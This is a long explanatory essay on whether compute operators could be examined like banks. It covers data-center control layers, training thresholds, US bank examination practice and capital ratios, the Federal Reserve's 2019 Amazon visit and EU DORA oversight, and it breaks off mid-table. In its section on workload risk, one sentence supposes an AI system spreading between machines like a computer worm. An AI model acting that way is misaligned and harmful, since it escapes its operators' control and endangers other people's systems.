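# Can the risks of compute operators be examined like bank balance sheets?

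## What would it mean to examine a compute operator like a bank?

A compute operator is a company that runs data centers full of AI chips, the processors that do the arithmetic behind AI models. Some operators rent the chips to customers, some use them for their own models, and many do both. Several writers on AI governance have proposed that governments oversee these companies, or the AI developers who depend on them, roughly as they oversee banks. A bank examiner is a public official with legal power to inspect a bank's records and premises and question its staff. The examiner judges the bank's condition from standard reports, the documents on individual loans, and the ratio of its loss-absorbing capital to its assets, weighted by their riskiness. An examiner at a data center would also find plenty of records, but much of the danger that worries these writers comes from what customers compute,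 which the operator may be unable to see.

### The operators and what each one controls

A data center has several layers: the building with its power and cooling, the chips and the servers that hold them, the system software that starts and manages the machines, and the users' code and data. An operator can give an examiner access only to the layers it controls, and operators differ considerably in which layers they control.

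The most familiar arrangement is a cloud company renting out virtual machines. A virtual machine is a share of a physical server that works for the customer like a separate computer. The cloud company controls the building, the chips and the hypervisor, the software that creates the virtual machines and keeps them apart. The customer controls the code and data inside its virtual machine. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed study of what operators could do for regulators, describes a similar division of responsibility for security. The cloud company secures the premises, hardware and network, while customers protect their own data and decide which of their employees may log in.

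A cloud company can also rent out whole machines, an arrangement called "bare metal". The company still controls the building and the chips, but the customer runs all the software on the server, including the operating system. Heim and colleagues note that the company also keeps control of the network.

A landlord that supplies only space and power controls less than either. It manages the building, electricity, cooling and physical access. The tenant brings the chips and decides everything they run, so the landlord may know how much power a room draws but very little about why.

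An AI developer with its own cluster (a group of linked computers that work on a task together) controls every layer, from the building to the data, so it could answer almost any question from an examiner. But there is no independent operator to check its answers. Heim and colleagues think the incentives for false reporting are unusually strong in this case, and also when the developer and operator are close partners, as OpenAI and Microsoft were when the paper was written. They suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspection, and compare the problem to the one financial regulators face when a commercial corporation runs its own bank.

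These arrangements are often combined. A developer may rent whole machines from a cloud company that leases its data hall from a landlord, so an examiner would have to question all three companies to fully understand what happens in that hall.

### What runs on the chips

A workload is a computing task that a customer or the operator runs on the chips. Training workloads build or change an AI model, and inference workloads run a finished one, for instance to answer a user's question. Training is usually measured in operations, each a single multiplication or addition. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 2.8 million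 hours to reach the European threshold, and ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days.

Neither threshold imposes any duty on inference. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) describes this as a growing gap, because a model can become more capable after training by sampling many answers, reasoning for longer or using software that gives it tools and a memory. An examiner who could recognize only large training runs would miss these gains.

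Telemetry and confidential computing both affect what anyone can see from outside a workload. Telemetry means the readings that chips give off as they run, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Operators already collect much of it to keep the machines healthy. A cloud company that controls the building, the chips and the hypervisor normally also has some technical means of looking into a customer's virtual machine, even if its contracts forbid it. Confidential computing aims to prevent this by running the workload in hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator cannot read.

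### Reporting, auditing, inspection and supervision

Proposals for oversight often use these four words loosely, but each activity yields different evidence. In reporting, a firm sends the authorities information in a fixed form, usually on a schedule. Every insured US bank files a call report, its standard financial report, each quarter. The European Union has a modest equivalent for data centers. Heim and colleagues mention that owners and operators of sites there with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report their energy performance.

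An audit goes further, because someone independent compares the firm's statements with its underlying records or with a published standard. In an inspection, officials gather the evidence themselves. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* explains that financial supervisors call their work "offsite" when they review submitted reports and public information, and "onsite" when they seek a firm's private information, even remotely.

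Supervision is the continuing oversight of individual firms by officials who have access to information and discretion in how they use it. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills traces this combination to bank oversight, where supervisors can read internal risk assessments, interview employees at every level and require changes when they notice a worrying pattern.

If an operator reports that it has 50,000 AI chips, an examiner can't verify the number from the report alone. An auditor can compare it with invoices and delivery notes, and an inspector can check serial numbers on site. A supervisor who has followed the company for years might notice that its electricity use has grown much faster than its reported stock of chips, and ask for an explanation. These checks work because the operator knows, or can find out, how many chips it has. Wider powers to demand information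 don't help when the operator lacks it. If the supervisor asked what data a customer was using to train a model, for example, a cloud company that had never seen the data could only pass on what the customer said.

### Three risks under one word

When people speak of the risk of a compute operator, they may mean any of three things.

The operator's **financial risk** is the chance that it cannot pay what it owes. Operators borrow heavily to buy chips, and Holovach (2026), in *Banks financing the AI build-out should learn from power markets*, warns that the lenders cannot see what those chips produce. Holovach proposes a reporting standard modeled on the energy industry's. A failure would also hurt people who rely on AI services. In England, around half of National Health Service trusts have access to AI tools that help radiologists review chest X-rays. Claudia Koon Ghee Wee, in Internet Policy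 Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?*, points out that when a provider is in financial distress, whether its service survives may depend on lenders, investors and operators who are not parties to the service contract.

**Facility risk** covers threats to the data center's security and reliability, including theft, sabotage, fire, power loss, and faults that take customers offline. Financial regulators already take an interest in it because banks run much of their technology on rented machines. PYMNTS's *UK Regulators Put Big Cloud Under Bank-Style Oversight* (2026) reports that cloud providers now face direct scrutiny over the resilience of the British financial system. AI gives thieves another target, model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Heim and colleagues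 also consider an attack on widely used models that shuts down dozens of critical services at once.

**Workload risk** is the risk that computing on the operator's chips will harm other people. A customer might train a model with dangerous capabilities and conceal it from a government that requires notice, or run an AI system that spreads between machines like a computer worm. When the operator is also an AI developer, the risk comes from its own workloads.

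These differences are easy to overlook in bank examination because a bank loses money when a borrower cannot repay. An examiner who studies the borrower's finances is therefore also studying the bank's. A data center operator does not automatically lose money when a customer causes harm. A customer who pays every bill on time may be running something very harmful in a well-guarded building, and the operator's accounts will show only revenue unless a court or regulator later holds the operator responsible for the damage.

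A measure that reduces one of the risks may make another harder to examine. Confidential computing lowers facility risk by preventing the operator from reading the workload, which protects a customer's model from prying or dishonest data center staff. But an examiner who relies on the operator's view can't read the workload either.

There is also no agreed way to measure workload risk. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* favors bank-style oversight but concedes that researchers do not agree on how to measure the safety of an AI model, whereas finance has widely accepted measures such as Value at Risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. The essay takes this as a reason to prefer flexible supervision to fixed rules. That may well be right, but an examiner would still have no standard figure to verify.

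### Who has compared operators with banks

The comparison with banks began with customers' identities and had little to do with balance sheets. In September 2023, Semafor's *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers* described a plan to make cloud companies tell the US government which customers were building powerful models. OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had been advocating similar rules, while others feared a surveillance program. One technology commentator welcomed the plan because it would in effect turn cloud companies into banks. He argued that the United States has more than 4,000 banks but only a handful of cloud companies that matter for AI, and that most of these already know financial compliance requirements because they serve banks. But he doubted that the amount of computing should trigger a report, because the customer's identity mattered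 more if the aim was to stop hostile users.

A month later Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recommended that the US government require know-your-customer checks, in which a company verifies who a customer is and who stands behind it before serving it. Microsoft had already proposed something similar. Heim and colleagues then developed the idea into a fuller scheme. They describe compute operators, which they call "compute providers", as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, able to secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do, and cut off customers who break the rules. They compare operators to "banks and other financial intermediaries" when discussing verification. Just as a bank can question a suspicious payment, an operator could ask a customer to justify an unusual pattern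 of use. They also expect similar evasion. Money launderers split large sums to stay below reporting limits, and a developer could split a training run among several operators.

In this version of the comparison, the operator is like a bank that must monitor its customers for the government under money-laundering law. Bank examiners have a different task, which is to judge whether the bank itself is sound. The two overlap when someone has to check that the bank or operator is monitoring its customers properly. Heim and colleagues accept that operators would need oversight of their own, with spot checks, perhaps licenses, and in the longer term prudential regulation, which in finance means rules to keep firms sound.

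Other writers borrow more directly from bank supervision but apply it to AI developers rather than compute operators. Wills would bar any developer that did not submit to supervision from certain activities, such as training a model above a set amount of computing. The abstract of the longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples. Google and Meta also run data centers, but Wills would supervise them because they develop advanced models. Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), in a *Wall Street Journal* commentary, called bank supervision "the best framework for overseeing the most advanced AI labs". The blog post *Experts Everywhere* (2026) quotes that passage to attack it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want an outside supervisor with authority to stop a laboratory's work, and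 say that bank supervision also began by agreement among the supervised banks before statute made it binding. Thomas (2026) prefers another financial model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry body under federal supervision, and reports that Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have since proposed versions of it.

Developers know their own code and data, but compute operators often don't know the code and data they host. Support for supervising developers is therefore weak evidence that the same method would work on a cloud company or a landlord. For operators, we need to ask separately how well an outsider can verify the risks in their finances, their facilities and the workloads on their chips.

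## How does an examiner check the risk a bank reports?

US banks report their own condition every quarter. Examiners start with those figures and test a small part of them against ledgers, documents and evidence from outside the bank. Three federal agencies share this work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve supervises other state-chartered banks and the companies that own banks. The agencies publish their manuals, so anyone can follow an examination from the quarterly report to its effect on the bank's capital.

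### The call report and off-site screening

The agencies issue the call report jointly, through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). According to the FFIEC's *Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income*, it consists of a balance sheet, an income statement and supporting schedules. Larger banks give more detail. Under the FFIEC's *General Instructions* (2023), most domestic banks with less than $5 billion in assets may use a short form, while a bank with $100 billion or more must complete the longest one. These schedules matter most for judging loans and capital:

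| Schedule | What the bank reports |
|---|---|
| RC | Assets, liabilities and equity on the last day of the quarter |
| RI | Income and expenses |
| RC-C | Loans by type, such as mortgages, farm loans and business loans |
| RC-N | Loans with late payments, and loans whose interest the bank no longer counts as income |
| RI-B | Loans written off, money recovered later, and changes in the allowance for expected losses |
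| RC-L | Undrawn credit lines, guarantees, derivatives and other items outside the balance sheet |
| RC-R | Capital, risk-weighted assets and the resulting ratios |

The FFIEC's *Instructions for Preparation of Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income* (2024) call for a bank's chief financial officer to vouch for the figures in a declaration and for directors to attest to them. Knowingly making a false entry in a bank's reports with intent to deceive regulators is a federal crime. Software also tests each report for arithmetic errors and flags unusual changes for the bank to explain.

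Examiners can then screen the bank from their offices using the Uniform Bank Performance Report, which compares a bank's ratios with those of similar banks. The FDIC's *RMS Manual of Examination Policies* (2024) directs them to look for rapid growth, heavy concentration in one kind of lending, and loan yields well above or below those of peers. A bank that earns unusually high interest may be lending to people who can't borrow more cheaply elsewhere. The agencies also run statistical models on call report data to estimate which banks are likely to deteriorate.

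Before a visit, examiners ask for material that isn't in the call report. The sample request list in the OCC's *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026) has more than two dozen items, including a list of every loan and its balance, lists of problem loans, reports on loans that broke the bank's own policies, recent audits, and a year of customer complaints. Examiners can compare these with each other before they open any loan files. If the bank's auditors criticized its property appraisals, for example, examiners can start there.

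### Choosing the loans

Examiners can't read every file, and the FDIC sets no minimum or maximum share of the portfolio for them to cover. They calculate the share afterward, for information only. Its manual puts more weight on covering the right types of loan, including late loans, loans the bank has renewed many times, loans to the bank's directors and staff, loans whose grade the bank recently raised, and loans made by loan officers with a poor record. Examiners fully review some loans and only discuss others with management. They usually judge car loans, credit cards and other small consumer loans by payment record, because reading thousands of small files would take too long.

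A sample that examiners pick by judgment is good for finding problems but can't show how common they are. The OCC illustrates this with a hypothetical test of whether a bank stops counting interest as income when a business borrower is unlikely to pay in full. The examiners start with 100 suspicious loans, of which 50 are more than 90 days late, 46 have a weak grade, two have a very weak grade, and two are both late and poorly graded. They test 24 loans, taking all four from the two smallest groups and ten from each of the larger ones. They find errors in all four loans from the small groups and in one of the other 20.

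The examiners didn't pick the 24 loans at random, so they can't reliably estimate the number of bad entries among the 100. Applying the sample's error rate of 21 percent (five in 24) to all 100 gives 21 bad entries, while scaling up each group separately gives only nine. The OCC allows examiners to report that they found five errors in 24 loans, but forbids them to estimate a rate for the whole portfolio from such a sample. To estimate a rate, they need a random sample from a well-defined group of loans. Examiners mostly use random samples for consumer and small-business loans, which are numerous and fairly alike.

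### Reading a loan file

A bank's file on a loan documents the borrower's finances, the collateral, the terms and the payment record. The examiner uses it to work out why the borrower wanted the money, where repayment should come from, and what the bank can seize if the borrower doesn't repay. The loan ledger shows the borrower's total debt and how it has changed. The examiner also compares the bank's description of the collateral with the collateral it holds.

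The FDIC's manual lists warning signs for each kind of document. A borrower may renew a loan repeatedly while paying back little of the principal, or add unpaid interest to the new balance. A company's net worth may have risen only because someone revalued its buildings. Its cash may have come from selling equipment, which it can do only once. The FDIC also warns that files can be incomplete because some banks deliberately keep sensitive letters elsewhere.

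One of the most useful checks is to trace a loan's proceeds into the borrower's deposit account and see how the borrower spent them. This can expose a fictitious loan, or one that a borrower took out for somebody else, but the FDIC complains that examiners often neglect it. The FDIC also requires examiners to verify a sample of loans that were paid off during the visit or just before it, and to trace where the money came from. A bank could otherwise hide a bad loan by lending someone else the money to repay it.

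Examiners can write to borrowers to confirm what they owe, match the full list of loans to the bank's general ledger, and inspect signatures, but they seldom use these stronger checks. The OCC reserves them for banks where examiners have serious concerns that the bank's own controls don't resolve. In an ordinary examination, officials don't independently confirm that most of the loans exist. They rely on auditors and the bank's systems. *Clinical supervision* (Woods, 2026) describes this reliance as a normal part of supervision in Britain and elsewhere.

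### From a loan's grade to the capital ratio

After reading the file, the examiner discusses doubtful cases with the loan officer and then settles on a grade. Most loans pass without criticism. The FDIC defines four categories for the rest:

- **Special Mention:** the loan has potential weaknesses that management should watch, but too little risk for an adverse grade.
- **Substandard:** a well-defined weakness puts repayment at risk, and there is a distinct possibility that the bank will lose something if nobody corrects it.
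- **Doubtful:** the weaknesses make full repayment highly questionable and improbable on present facts.
- **Loss:** the loan, or part of it, is worth so little that the bank should no longer count it as an asset, even if it may recover something later.

If the bank's own grades have proved accurate, examiners may use them instead of regrading the portfolio. They then use the sample mainly to test the bank's grading.

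Grades affect capital through the allowance for credit losses. Under current US accounting rules, a bank estimates the losses it expects over the life of its loans and sets aside an allowance for them. Additions to the allowance count as an expense, so they reduce profit and therefore capital. When the bank writes off a loan, it subtracts the same amount from the loan and from the allowance. The FDIC expects banks to promptly write off amounts graded Loss. It generally doesn't require a write-off for Doubtful loans, though a worse grade may oblige the bank to raise its allowance.

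Suppose a bank has $100m of assets and $7.5m of capital. An examiner reviews a $5m business loan, for which the bank has set nothing aside, and finds that the bank will lose half of it. This example ignores tax and uses illustrative risk weights, since the real rules have many more categories.

| | Weight | Before | Weighted | After | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business loans | 100% | $60m | $60m | $57.5m | $57.5m |
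| Mortgages | 50% | $30m | $15m | $30m | $15m |
| Treasury bills | 0% | $10m | $0 | $10m | $0 |
| **Total assets** | | **$100m** | **$75m** | **$97.5m** | **$72.5m** |
| **Capital** | | **$7.5m** | | **$5m** | |
| **Capital ratio** | | | **10%** | | **6.9%** |

The bank records an expense of $2.5m, which reduces its capital to $5m. It also writes the loan down by $2.5m, so risk-weighted assets fall to $72.5m. The ratio drops from 7.5/75, or 10 percent, to 5/72.5, or 6.9 percent. The loss equals 2.5 percent of the bank's assets but a third of its capital. US rules require a total capital ratio of at least 8 percent, and at least 10 percent for a bank to count as "well capitalized". If the $7.5m is the bank's total capital, a decision about one loan has taken the bank from well capitalized to below the minimum.

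The result depends heavily on the examiner's judgment. If the examiner had expected the bank to lose only a fifth of the loan, or $1m, the ratio would have been 6.5/74, or 8.8 percent, and the bank would have stayed above the minimum. Two competent people could disagree by that much about a struggling company.

The capital ratio also doesn't measure the chance that a bank will fail. Tarullo points out in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that nobody can measure this directly, so regulators use capital and liquidity as substitutes. Treasury bills have a risk weight of zero because the US government is very unlikely to default. A thirty-year Treasury bond could also have a weight of zero and still lose much of its market value when interest rates rise. The OCC therefore has examiners consider seven kinds of risk, including interest rates, liquidity and operations, most of which they can't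 assess from the capital ratio.

### Promises outside the balance sheet

A bank can also take on risk without making a loan. It may promise to lend in the future or guarantee someone else's debt, and the balance sheet won't show a loan until the customer draws on the promise. Banks report these exposures in Schedule RC-L. To calculate risk-weighted assets, they multiply the amount of each promise by a conversion factor to get an equivalent loan amount, then apply the usual risk weight.

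If the bank in the example had also promised a business a $10m credit line, the promise would count as $5m of business loans, using an illustrative factor of 50 percent. Risk-weighted assets would be $80m, and the original ratio would be 9.4 percent instead of 10 percent. If the business drew the whole amount and the bank raised the money from depositors, risk-weighted assets would reach $85m and the ratio would fall to 8.8 percent, even though the bank had lost no money.

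An examiner can read the contract for a credit line as easily as one for a loan. The FDIC and the OCC include credit lines in loan reviews. The FFIEC also requires banks with at least $10 billion in assets to break down their loans and undrawn commitments to financial companies that don't take deposits.

A bank's capital ratio may still understate the risk in its contracts. *Securitization without Risk Transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) studied the separate entities that banks had set up before the 2007–2009 financial crisis to hold assets and borrow against them. These entities held $1.3 trillion of assets. Banks guaranteed them, but structured the guarantees so that they had to hold little capital against them. When investors stopped lending to the entities, most of the losses stayed with the banks. The guarantees were explicit, so the problem was more the capital rules than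 missing documents. An unwritten expectation that a bank will rescue a fund it sponsors is harder to examine, because there may be no contract until the bank decides to pay.

### Why outsiders can check the figures

Examiners can do this work partly because banks express almost everything in money. A car loan and a shopping-center loan are very different, but an examiner can add their expected losses and compare the sum with capital. Computing has no obvious common unit like this, which makes it harder to design a capital ratio for compute operators.

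Under double-entry bookkeeping, a bank records every transaction at least twice. When it makes a $5m loan, it adds $5m to its loans and, typically, $5m to the borrower's deposit account. If someone changes only one entry, the books no longer balance. This protects against careless or isolated falsification, but a determined fraudster can invent both entries for a fictitious loan, so examiners trace where loan proceeds went.

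An examiner can also check a loan against the borrower's records. A real company's accounts should show the debt, and its tax returns, bank statements and audited accounts provide further evidence of whether it can pay. A letter from the borrower confirming the debt is much stronger evidence than another document from the bank, because the borrower usually has no reason to help the bank exaggerate what it is owed. The check fails if the borrower and the banker are cooperating, and the FDIC warns that insiders sometimes take loans in the name of an apparently unrelated person.

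An examiner can value a loan's collateral separately. An appraiser can compare an office building with similar buildings that sold recently, and land records show whether other lenders have a claim on it. Appraisals are less reliable for unusual property with few buyers, and they can all be too high when a whole market is overpriced.

Finally, examiners can compare a bank's past grades with whether the borrowers repaid. If a bank rates a thousand loans as safe and a hundred default within two years, its grading was probably poor. Examiners can use that record to decide how far to trust the bank's current grades. A bank can delay defaults by renewing loans that borrowers can't repay, so repeated renewals are a warning sign. But it can't easily do this forever, because it needs cash to pay its depositors and creditors.

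These features work best for an ordinary loan to an independent borrower, and less well for a complicated security that rarely trades or any asset valued mainly with the bank's own model.

### Are banks opaque even so?

Researchers have disagreed about whether banks are unusually hard for outsiders to understand. In *Rating Banks*, Morgan (2002) measured this difficulty by how often the rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's graded the same bond differently. When two expert firms disagree about a bond, the issuer's risk is probably hard to see. Among nearly 8,000 bonds that US companies issued between 1983 and 1993, the agencies disagreed more often about banks and insurers than about other companies. Disagreement about banks grew with their holdings of loans and trading assets, and with their reliance on borrowed money.

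*Market Evidence on the Opaqueness of Banking Firms' Assets* (Flannery, Kwan and Nimalendran, 2004) looked at share trading instead. If some investors know much more about a company than others, dealers protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. The researchers compared trading in US bank holding companies with trading in nonfinancial companies of similar size from 1990 to 1997. Large banks' shares traded much like those of their matches. Smaller banks' shares traded less often than their matches' but had similar price gaps, so the researchers found little sign that banks were especially opaque.

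The two results could both be right. Bond raters care mostly about the chance of a severe loss, while share traders care about all changes in value. Morgan's sample also included a period of severe trouble in US banking, whereas the 1990s were mostly calmer. In a later study covering 1993 to 2009, Flannery, Kwan and Nimalendran again found only limited evidence that banks were unusually opaque in normal times. During crises, however, bank shares became more costly to trade relative to other companies' shares, as one would expect if some investors knew much more than others. So public information about banks may be least adequate during crises, when people need it most. None of these studies directly tests examiners, who can read private loan files.

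### How quickly an examination goes stale

An examiner's conclusions include a confidential rating from 1, the best, to 5. The rating is now called CAMELS, which stands for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. In *Predicting Bank Failures*, Cole and Gunther (1998) compared an earlier version of the rating with a statistical model that used only public accounting data. They tested which better separated the banks that failed from those that survived during the wave of US failures in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The model usually did better once a rating was more than about two quarters old.

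US law has generally required a full examination every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. A rating is therefore more than six months old about half the time on a 12-month cycle, and about two-thirds of the time on an 18-month cycle. Examining every bank more often would take much more staff time. Michael Hsu, who led the OCC until February 2025, wrote for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that an examination can occupy up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks.

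In *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, Berger, Davies and Flannery (2000) reached a similar conclusion for large bank holding companies. They found that supervisors predicted future changes in performance less accurately than bond and share prices did, but that supervisors might do better when their inspections were recent.

The model can't replace the visits, because its predictions depend on accurate accounts and examiners help keep the accounts accurate. *Loss Underreporting and the Auditing Role of Bank Exams* (Gunther and Moore, 2003) compared banks' original reports with their later corrections and found that examinations led some banks to admit larger losses. If examiners stopped opening loan files, banks would have less reason to report bad loans promptly, and the model's predictions would probably get worse.

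### When banks calculate their own risk

The worked example used fixed weights, so the bank could change its ratio only by changing its assets, its capital or the way it classified a loan. International rules have also allowed large banks to calculate some requirements with their own models. If the bank's model produced a weight of 70 percent for business loans instead of 100, its risk-weighted assets would fall from $75m to $57m and its ratio would rise from 10 to 13.2 percent, even though its borrowers would be as risky as before.

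*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studied Germany's introduction of the model-based approach. Banks moved their loan portfolios to the new system at different times, so the researchers could compare loans under the two systems during the same period. The banks' models underestimated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often than loans under the older rules, yet had lower risk weights. Banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that lenders recognized the extra risk even though the models they used for regulators did not reflect it.

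In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found similar behavior in trading at large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2012. They counted how often each bank's daily trading loss exceeded its reported Value at Risk. At the usual 99 percent level, this should happen on one trading day in a hundred, or about 0.6 times a quarter. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, the following quarter had more than one additional excess loss. Banks also understated their risk more often when the whole financial system was under stress.

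Banks have an incentive to understate risk partly because a lower estimate reduces the capital they need today, while regulators raise the requirement only after losses have exceeded the estimate too often. A bank short of capital may gladly accept the chance of a higher requirement later in return for a lower one now.

In both studies, researchers caught the understatement by comparing forecasts with what later happened. Borrowers defaulted or paid, and each trading day ended with a gain or loss. The ability to make this comparison is an advantage of banking, but examiners can make it only after the bank has taken the risk. It also works much better for frequent events than for rare ones. An examiner can't tell from a hundred quiet trading days whether a bank's estimate of a once-in-a-generation loss is accurate.

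### What US regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

The agencies have told examiners to concentrate on risks that could cause substantial financial harm, a change the OCC and FDIC proposed in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *FDIC Tells Staff to Narrow Bank Examinations Ahead of Final Rule* reported that in December 2025, before the rule was final, the FDIC told examiners in a memo to revise or close earlier findings that did not fit the new focus.

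The two agencies completed the rule in August 2026, and it took effect on November 2. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice", the legal ground for many enforcement actions. The practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's finances already, or be likely, if it continues, to do so or to create a material risk for the deposit insurance fund. The rule also sets a uniform standard for "matters requiring attention", formal findings that examiners expect a bank to correct. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule, but Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) reports that the Fed has adopted comparable standards through guidance.

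Critics objected that poor procedures and documents can warn of financial trouble before it appears in the accounts. The agencies replied in the Federal Register (2026) that their supervisory experience did not support this. They added that examiners could still make nonbinding observations about procedures and take formal action if weak procedures met the new standard. Supporters of the rule argued that examiners had spent too much of banks' time on matters with little bearing on the banks' safety.

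The FDIC itself partly supports the critics. It warns in its 2024 manual that credit risk may grow if managers leave gaps in loan documents uncorrected. But without recent accounts from the borrower or a credible appraisal, it is much harder for an examiner to decide whether a $5m loan is sound or half lost, so the examiner may have trouble showing that the missing documents threaten the bank's finances.

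The agencies have also proposed basing CAMELS ratings on factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition, and accepted comments until August 17 (FFIEC, 2026). According to Orrick's *FFIEC proposes revisions to interagency bank rating system* (2026), the proposal would end the special consideration examiners give to management when deciding the overall rating. Loan review has changed less. In June, the OCC announced a new lending handbook to replace several older publications (*Credit Risk*, 2026), but its examiners still choose loans, read the files and test the bank's grades.

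## What happened when financial regulators examined cloud companies?

Banks rent much of their computing, so financial regulators already have some power to examine the companies that provide it. The Federal Reserve sent examiners to Amazon in 2019, and the European Union and the United Kingdom have since created permanent oversight of the largest cloud companies. These are the closest precedents for examining a compute operator. But the regulators wanted to know whether financial firms could rely on the cloud companies' services, and had little reason to ask what those companies' other customers were computing.

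### The Federal Reserve's visit to Amazon

In April 2019, Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon facility in Virginia. Nearly everything the public knows about the visit comes from one *Wall Street Journal* report that August, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the visit. Other outlets summarized the report, so their accounts don't independently confirm it.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond led the visit, using the same examiners who supervised Capital One, a bank that kept data on Amazon's servers, according to American Banker's *Fed's examination of the cloud; lawmakers seek meeting with CapOne, Amazon*. They concentrated on resilience and backup, meaning Amazon's ability to keep its systems running through a failure and recover data afterward. Singh reported in *U.S. Regulators Inspected Amazon Cloud Unit When Capital One Breach Was Underway* that Amazon let the examiners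 read some documents on its laptops but take nothing away. An Amazon employee escorted them, according to PYMNTS. It is unclear whether they saw any servers.

These conditions were much tighter than those of an ordinary bank examination, where officials receive lists of loans, audits and complaints before arriving. Examiners who can't keep copies will struggle to compare documents later or to show a puzzling one to a specialist.

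After the visit, the examiners asked for more documents. Banking Dive reports that Amazon demanded to know how the regulator would store and use its data, who would have access to it, and for how long. These were reasonable concerns, since a detailed description of Amazon's backup systems could help an attacker. But a bank can't normally withhold its loan files until it is satisfied with the answers. It is not publicly known whether Amazon eventually supplied the documents.

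Congressional staff discussed the episode in *AI and the Evolution of Cloud Computing* (2019), a House Financial Services Committee memo for a hearing that October. They suggested that cloud companies might hesitate to take on banks as clients because of the added supervision. They also doubted that bank regulators had the expertise to examine a cloud company effectively.

The visit took place while someone was stealing data from Capital One. Singh dates the breach from March 12 to July 17 and reports that it exposed the personal data of 106 million credit card applicants. Prosecutors charged a former Amazon employee. The examiners reportedly didn't know about the theft, but they may not have been at fault. They had come to study backup systems, and Capital One itself learned of the theft only in July, from an outsider's tip. Prosecutors traced the breach to a misconfigured firewall, and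 cloud customers are responsible for many such settings.

The House memo also describes a May 2019 warning from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission's examiners had examined brokers and investment advisers who stored records in the cloud and found that they did not always use the security features available to them. An examiner who visited only the cloud company might have found good security features and never learned that some customers had left them off.

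Arthur Lindo, a deputy director in the Federal Reserve's supervision division, later said that the Federal Reserve would conduct more such examinations and was hiring staff for them, according to the Risk.net article *Fed hiring more staff to examine cloud providers*. The Federal Reserve does not appear to have published findings from the 2019 visit or any later one.

### What US law allows

The legal basis for such visits is the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, which appears in GovInfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*. When a bank pays another company to perform certain services for it, federal banking agencies may examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. Examiners can therefore still inspect a bank's ledger after the bank moves it to Amazon's computers. The bank must notify its regulator of the arrangement within 30 days.

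The agencies may examine only the services a supplier provides to a bank. The Act gives them broader power over "bank service companies", which banks own. They may examine one of these companies to the same extent as the bank that is its main investor. Amazon is not a bank service company, so examiners must rely on the narrower power.

Suppose a bank keeps its deposit ledger on a cloud company's servers, and an AI start-up trains a model in the same building. An examiner could ask about the ledger's backups, the building's power supply and who can enter the server room. But the Act gives the examiner no authority over the start-up's training, because the cloud company is not running it for a bank.

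Regulators have also complained that their powers over suppliers are limited. Banking Dive reports that Jelena McWilliams, who chaired the FDIC in 2019, said her agency had "limited ability" to examine them. According to the House memo, the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, had no authority to examine their suppliers.

### The European regime

European officials have much more detailed powers under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation on technology risk in finance that has applied since January 2025. The three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets may designate a technology company as critical to the financial sector and then oversee it directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators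 consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

The authorities start with registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. The European Supervisory Authorities' guide *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (2025) lists what they consider: how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its financial customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. The registers give officials evidence that the supplier doesn't control, much as a borrower's accounts help a bank examiner check a loan. But only financial firms fill them in, so they don't cover the supplier's other customers.

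Each designated company has a lead overseer, whichever of the three authorities is responsible for the largest share of the assets held by the company's financial customers. Much of the work is done by a joint examination team, with staff from the European authorities and those customers' national regulators.

The team reviews a company's organization charts, technology budgets, security tests, risk reports and audited accounts. It can use them to compare companies, roughly as bank examiners compare call reports. These documents don't produce a single risk figure like a capital ratio, however, so the team must judge whether the company's arrangements are good enough. DORA directs it to assess:

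- the security and continuity of services, including the physical security of data centers
- governance, risk management and the handling of incidents
- the testing and auditing of systems
- whether financial firms can move their data and applications elsewhere.

Overseers can also make recommendations about subcontracting, because a cloud company may itself depend on another supplier.

If the team needs more evidence, the lead overseer can open an investigation or inspect the company's premises. The text of DORA on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, gives officials different powers inside and outside the EU:

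| Power | At premises in the EU | At premises elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents | Yes | With consent |
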